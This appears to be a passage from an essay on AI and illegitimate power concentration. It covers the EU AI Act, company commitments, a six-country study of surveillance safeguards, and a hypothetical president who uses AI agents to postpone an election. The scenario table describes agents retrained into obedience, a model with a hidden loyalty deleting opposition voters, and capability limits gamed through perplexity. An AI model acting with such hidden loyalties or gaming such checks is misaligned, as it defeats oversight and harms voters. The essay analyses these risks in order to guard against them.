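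The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. They may also search recorded footage later, and the rules for that are among the duties that the EU postponed to December 2027, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). The Act doesn't cover military and national-security uses, which is a large gap if the worry is a coup.

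Hungary tested the ban almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at forbidden gatherings. The obvious target was the Budapest Pride march. Civil rights groups said this broke the AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police later said they would not punish participants. The size of the crowd probably influenced that decision more than the Act did. The Act relies heavily on national authorities to enforce it, and a government that wants to identify protesters is unlikely to set up an authority that stops it.

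*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) criticises the Act for regulating AI mostly by what people use it for, as if it were a product, and so paying less attention to who controls the most capable systems. This is fair, but a law about uses can still matter, because a ban on social scoring makes one tool of control illegal, whoever owns the model.

### Company promises

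Some AI companies have promised not to help anyone seize power, themselves included. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic", and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and the rules it published for its models in 2025 exclude mass surveillance.

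Anthropic's wording is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, and is more useful than a promise about the company's own conduct because it is meant to shape what the model does. But Anthropic can rewrite its own document. The January version also covers only Anthropic's general models, and some specialised ones don't fully follow it. A government that wanted a compliant model would presumably ask for a specialised one.

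Contracts are harder to change than promises because a government can't alter a supplier's terms on its own, but it can still punish the supplier or find another. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many people who might seize power would only try if an easy opportunity came up.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

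*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines how safeguards work in practice by comparing six AI systems in six countries: licence-plate cameras in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in Britain, a welfare-fraud system in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender, the policing platform in Xinjiang and the facial recognition in Moscow's metro. It follows each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, using official documents, audits, leaked material and journalists' investigations.

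At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

| Characteristic | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| More power to coerce | Lavender fed targets to the military with an error rate of about 10% |
| Weaker accountability | Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services |
| Symbolic safeguards | American police gave vague reasons for searching licence-plate records |
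| Control of information | Xinjiang's platform combines medical, location and phone data |
| Repression in advance | Moscow police detained former protesters before public holidays |
| Lines between insiders and outsiders | Amsterdam's system wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

The symbolic safeguards matter most for the measures in this section. When the Israeli military used Lavender, the rule that a human must decide was formally still in place, and the military said that analysts checked every target the system suggested. According to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace one analyst can approve 180 targets an hour, and with a 10% error rate about 18 of them would be the wrong people.

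The American example is less deadly but probably more typical. Police who search the licence-plate records have to state a purpose, but many wrote something so vague that an auditor could not tell whether an officer was investigating a murder or looking up his former wife. A field that accepted only a case number, and checked it, would be harder to abuse. Sania and colleagues similarly recommend building safeguards into the software instead of trusting users to follow procedures.

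The researchers expected the features that enable repression to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, and concluded that the type of government doesn't fully explain them. The evidence for that is limited, because they chose six systems that were already controversial and didn't look for features that prevent repression. Their material suggests that the type of government still matters a great deal. Amsterdam tested its system, published the results and shut it down when it did worse than the old method. Xinjiang's platform helped put large numbers of people in camps, and no court or newspaper there could stop it.

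### When safety puts power in fewer hands

Some rules that make AI safer also put control of it in fewer hands. A licensing system could keep reckless companies from building dangerous models, but large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, and whoever grants the licences gains power over everyone who needs one. Limits on open models keep terrorists from getting them, but also block small countries that want to stop depending on American suppliers.

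A single national AI project is the extreme case. Davidson and colleagues accept that it could reduce the pressure to race, leave more time for safety and protect the models better from foreign spies. But nobody of equal skill could check it, it would have little reason to share its best models, and every ministry would be its customer. They would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary. In that case they would want legislators, courts and preferably allied governments to supervise it, and several companies to sell access to its models. As a precedent for sharing control, they cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons.

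A rough calculation suggests the choice is less stark than it sounds. Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of leaking or misusing it, and that if one plots to seize power, each of the others has a 50% chance of noticing.

| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one leak or misuse in a year | Chance that nobody notices a plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
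| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |

With these invented numbers, going from one organisation to ten removes nearly all the risk of an unnoticed plot, while going from ten to a hundred mostly increases the risk of leaks. If a leak could kill millions, even a 10% chance of one each year would be far too high. The ten organisations also have to be independent, so ten agencies that answer to the same president would count as one.

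The proposals of late 2026 for joint limits on AI raise the same problem. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, according to The Next Web (November 2026). They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words.

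A joint limit on AI capability could disperse power. If the leading company had to wait at the limit, its rivals could catch up before it turned a lead of months into one of years. But if a committee of the leading companies decided when to raise the limit, a handful of executives would decide how capable everyone's AI may be. They might also set conditions that only their own companies could meet.

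Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity is a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. His objection matters for coups as well as accidents, because a company could keep its model's text prediction just inside the limit while training it to plan, persuade and write military strategy, the abilities a plotter would want.

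Competition law could also make it harder for AI companies to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law exists partly to keep a few companies from running a market together, so the concern is substantive. A government could exempt the companies or set the limit itself. A government limit would give voters some say, but it would also give the head of government another way to pressure the companies.

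### A president who wants to postpone an election

Imagine a president who is three weeks from an election he expects to lose. AI agents run the election office, print the ballots and direct most of the police's drones. He announces that foreign hackers have attacked the voting system and orders the agents to postpone the vote by six months.

| What the president does | What could stop him | What happens without it |
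|---|---|---|
| Asks an AI adviser for a plan to stay in office | The developer's rule against helping, and logs that several people read | He gets a detailed plan that nobody else has seen |
| Declares an emergency | A rule that an emergency can't move an election, and an early vote in parliament | He can postpone the election again and again |
| Orders the election agents to cancel the vote | Agents that refuse unlawful orders and notify a court | The ballots don't exist when the court finally rules |
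| Has technicians retrain the agents | Approval by several independent bodies, and a fingerprint of the model | An obedient version is running by the evening |
| Sends drones to close polling stations | Approval by several officers and a judge | The stations close, with no policeman who might refuse |
| Lets the vote go ahead but uses a hidden loyalty to delete opposition voters | Audits, and an opposition with AI good enough to check the register | He wins, and few people know why |

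A 21-day expiry date would not by itself protect this election, because the emergency could last until polling day. Having several suppliers of agents might not help either, since the president could replace any supplier whose agents refused. Whistleblowers could expose him at any stage, but only if enough people were still employed to see what was happening.

The agents will find it hardest to judge whether the order is unlawful. In August 2020 Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, postponed an election by four weeks because of a Covid-19 outbreak. She had the legal power to do so and held the vote in October. An agent that refused every postponement would have wrongly refused a lawful order.

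Senegal's case was much harder. On 3 February 2024 President Macky Sall called off an election due later that month. Two days later parliament voted to delay it until December, after police had removed opposition members from the chamber. The Constitutional Council did not rule the delay illegal until 15 February. Senegal voted in March, and the opposition's candidate won. Agents that simply followed the latest law would have stopped preparing for the election during the ten days between parliament's vote and the ruling. A better instruction would be to keep preparing for the original date until a court had ruled, since it is easier to throw away unused ballots than to print millions in a week.

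This works only if the court is independent. The six barriers in the table can fail together. If they were separate and each had a 50% chance of holding, the president would get past all of them less than 2% of the time. But if he has already filled the court with his supporters, the judges will rule that the postponement is legal, and the law-following agents will then carry it out. The judge who has to approve the drones may also be a supporter. And if the court rules against him and he ignores it, somebody still has to make him leave, which may take police officers and a public willing to protest in large numbers.
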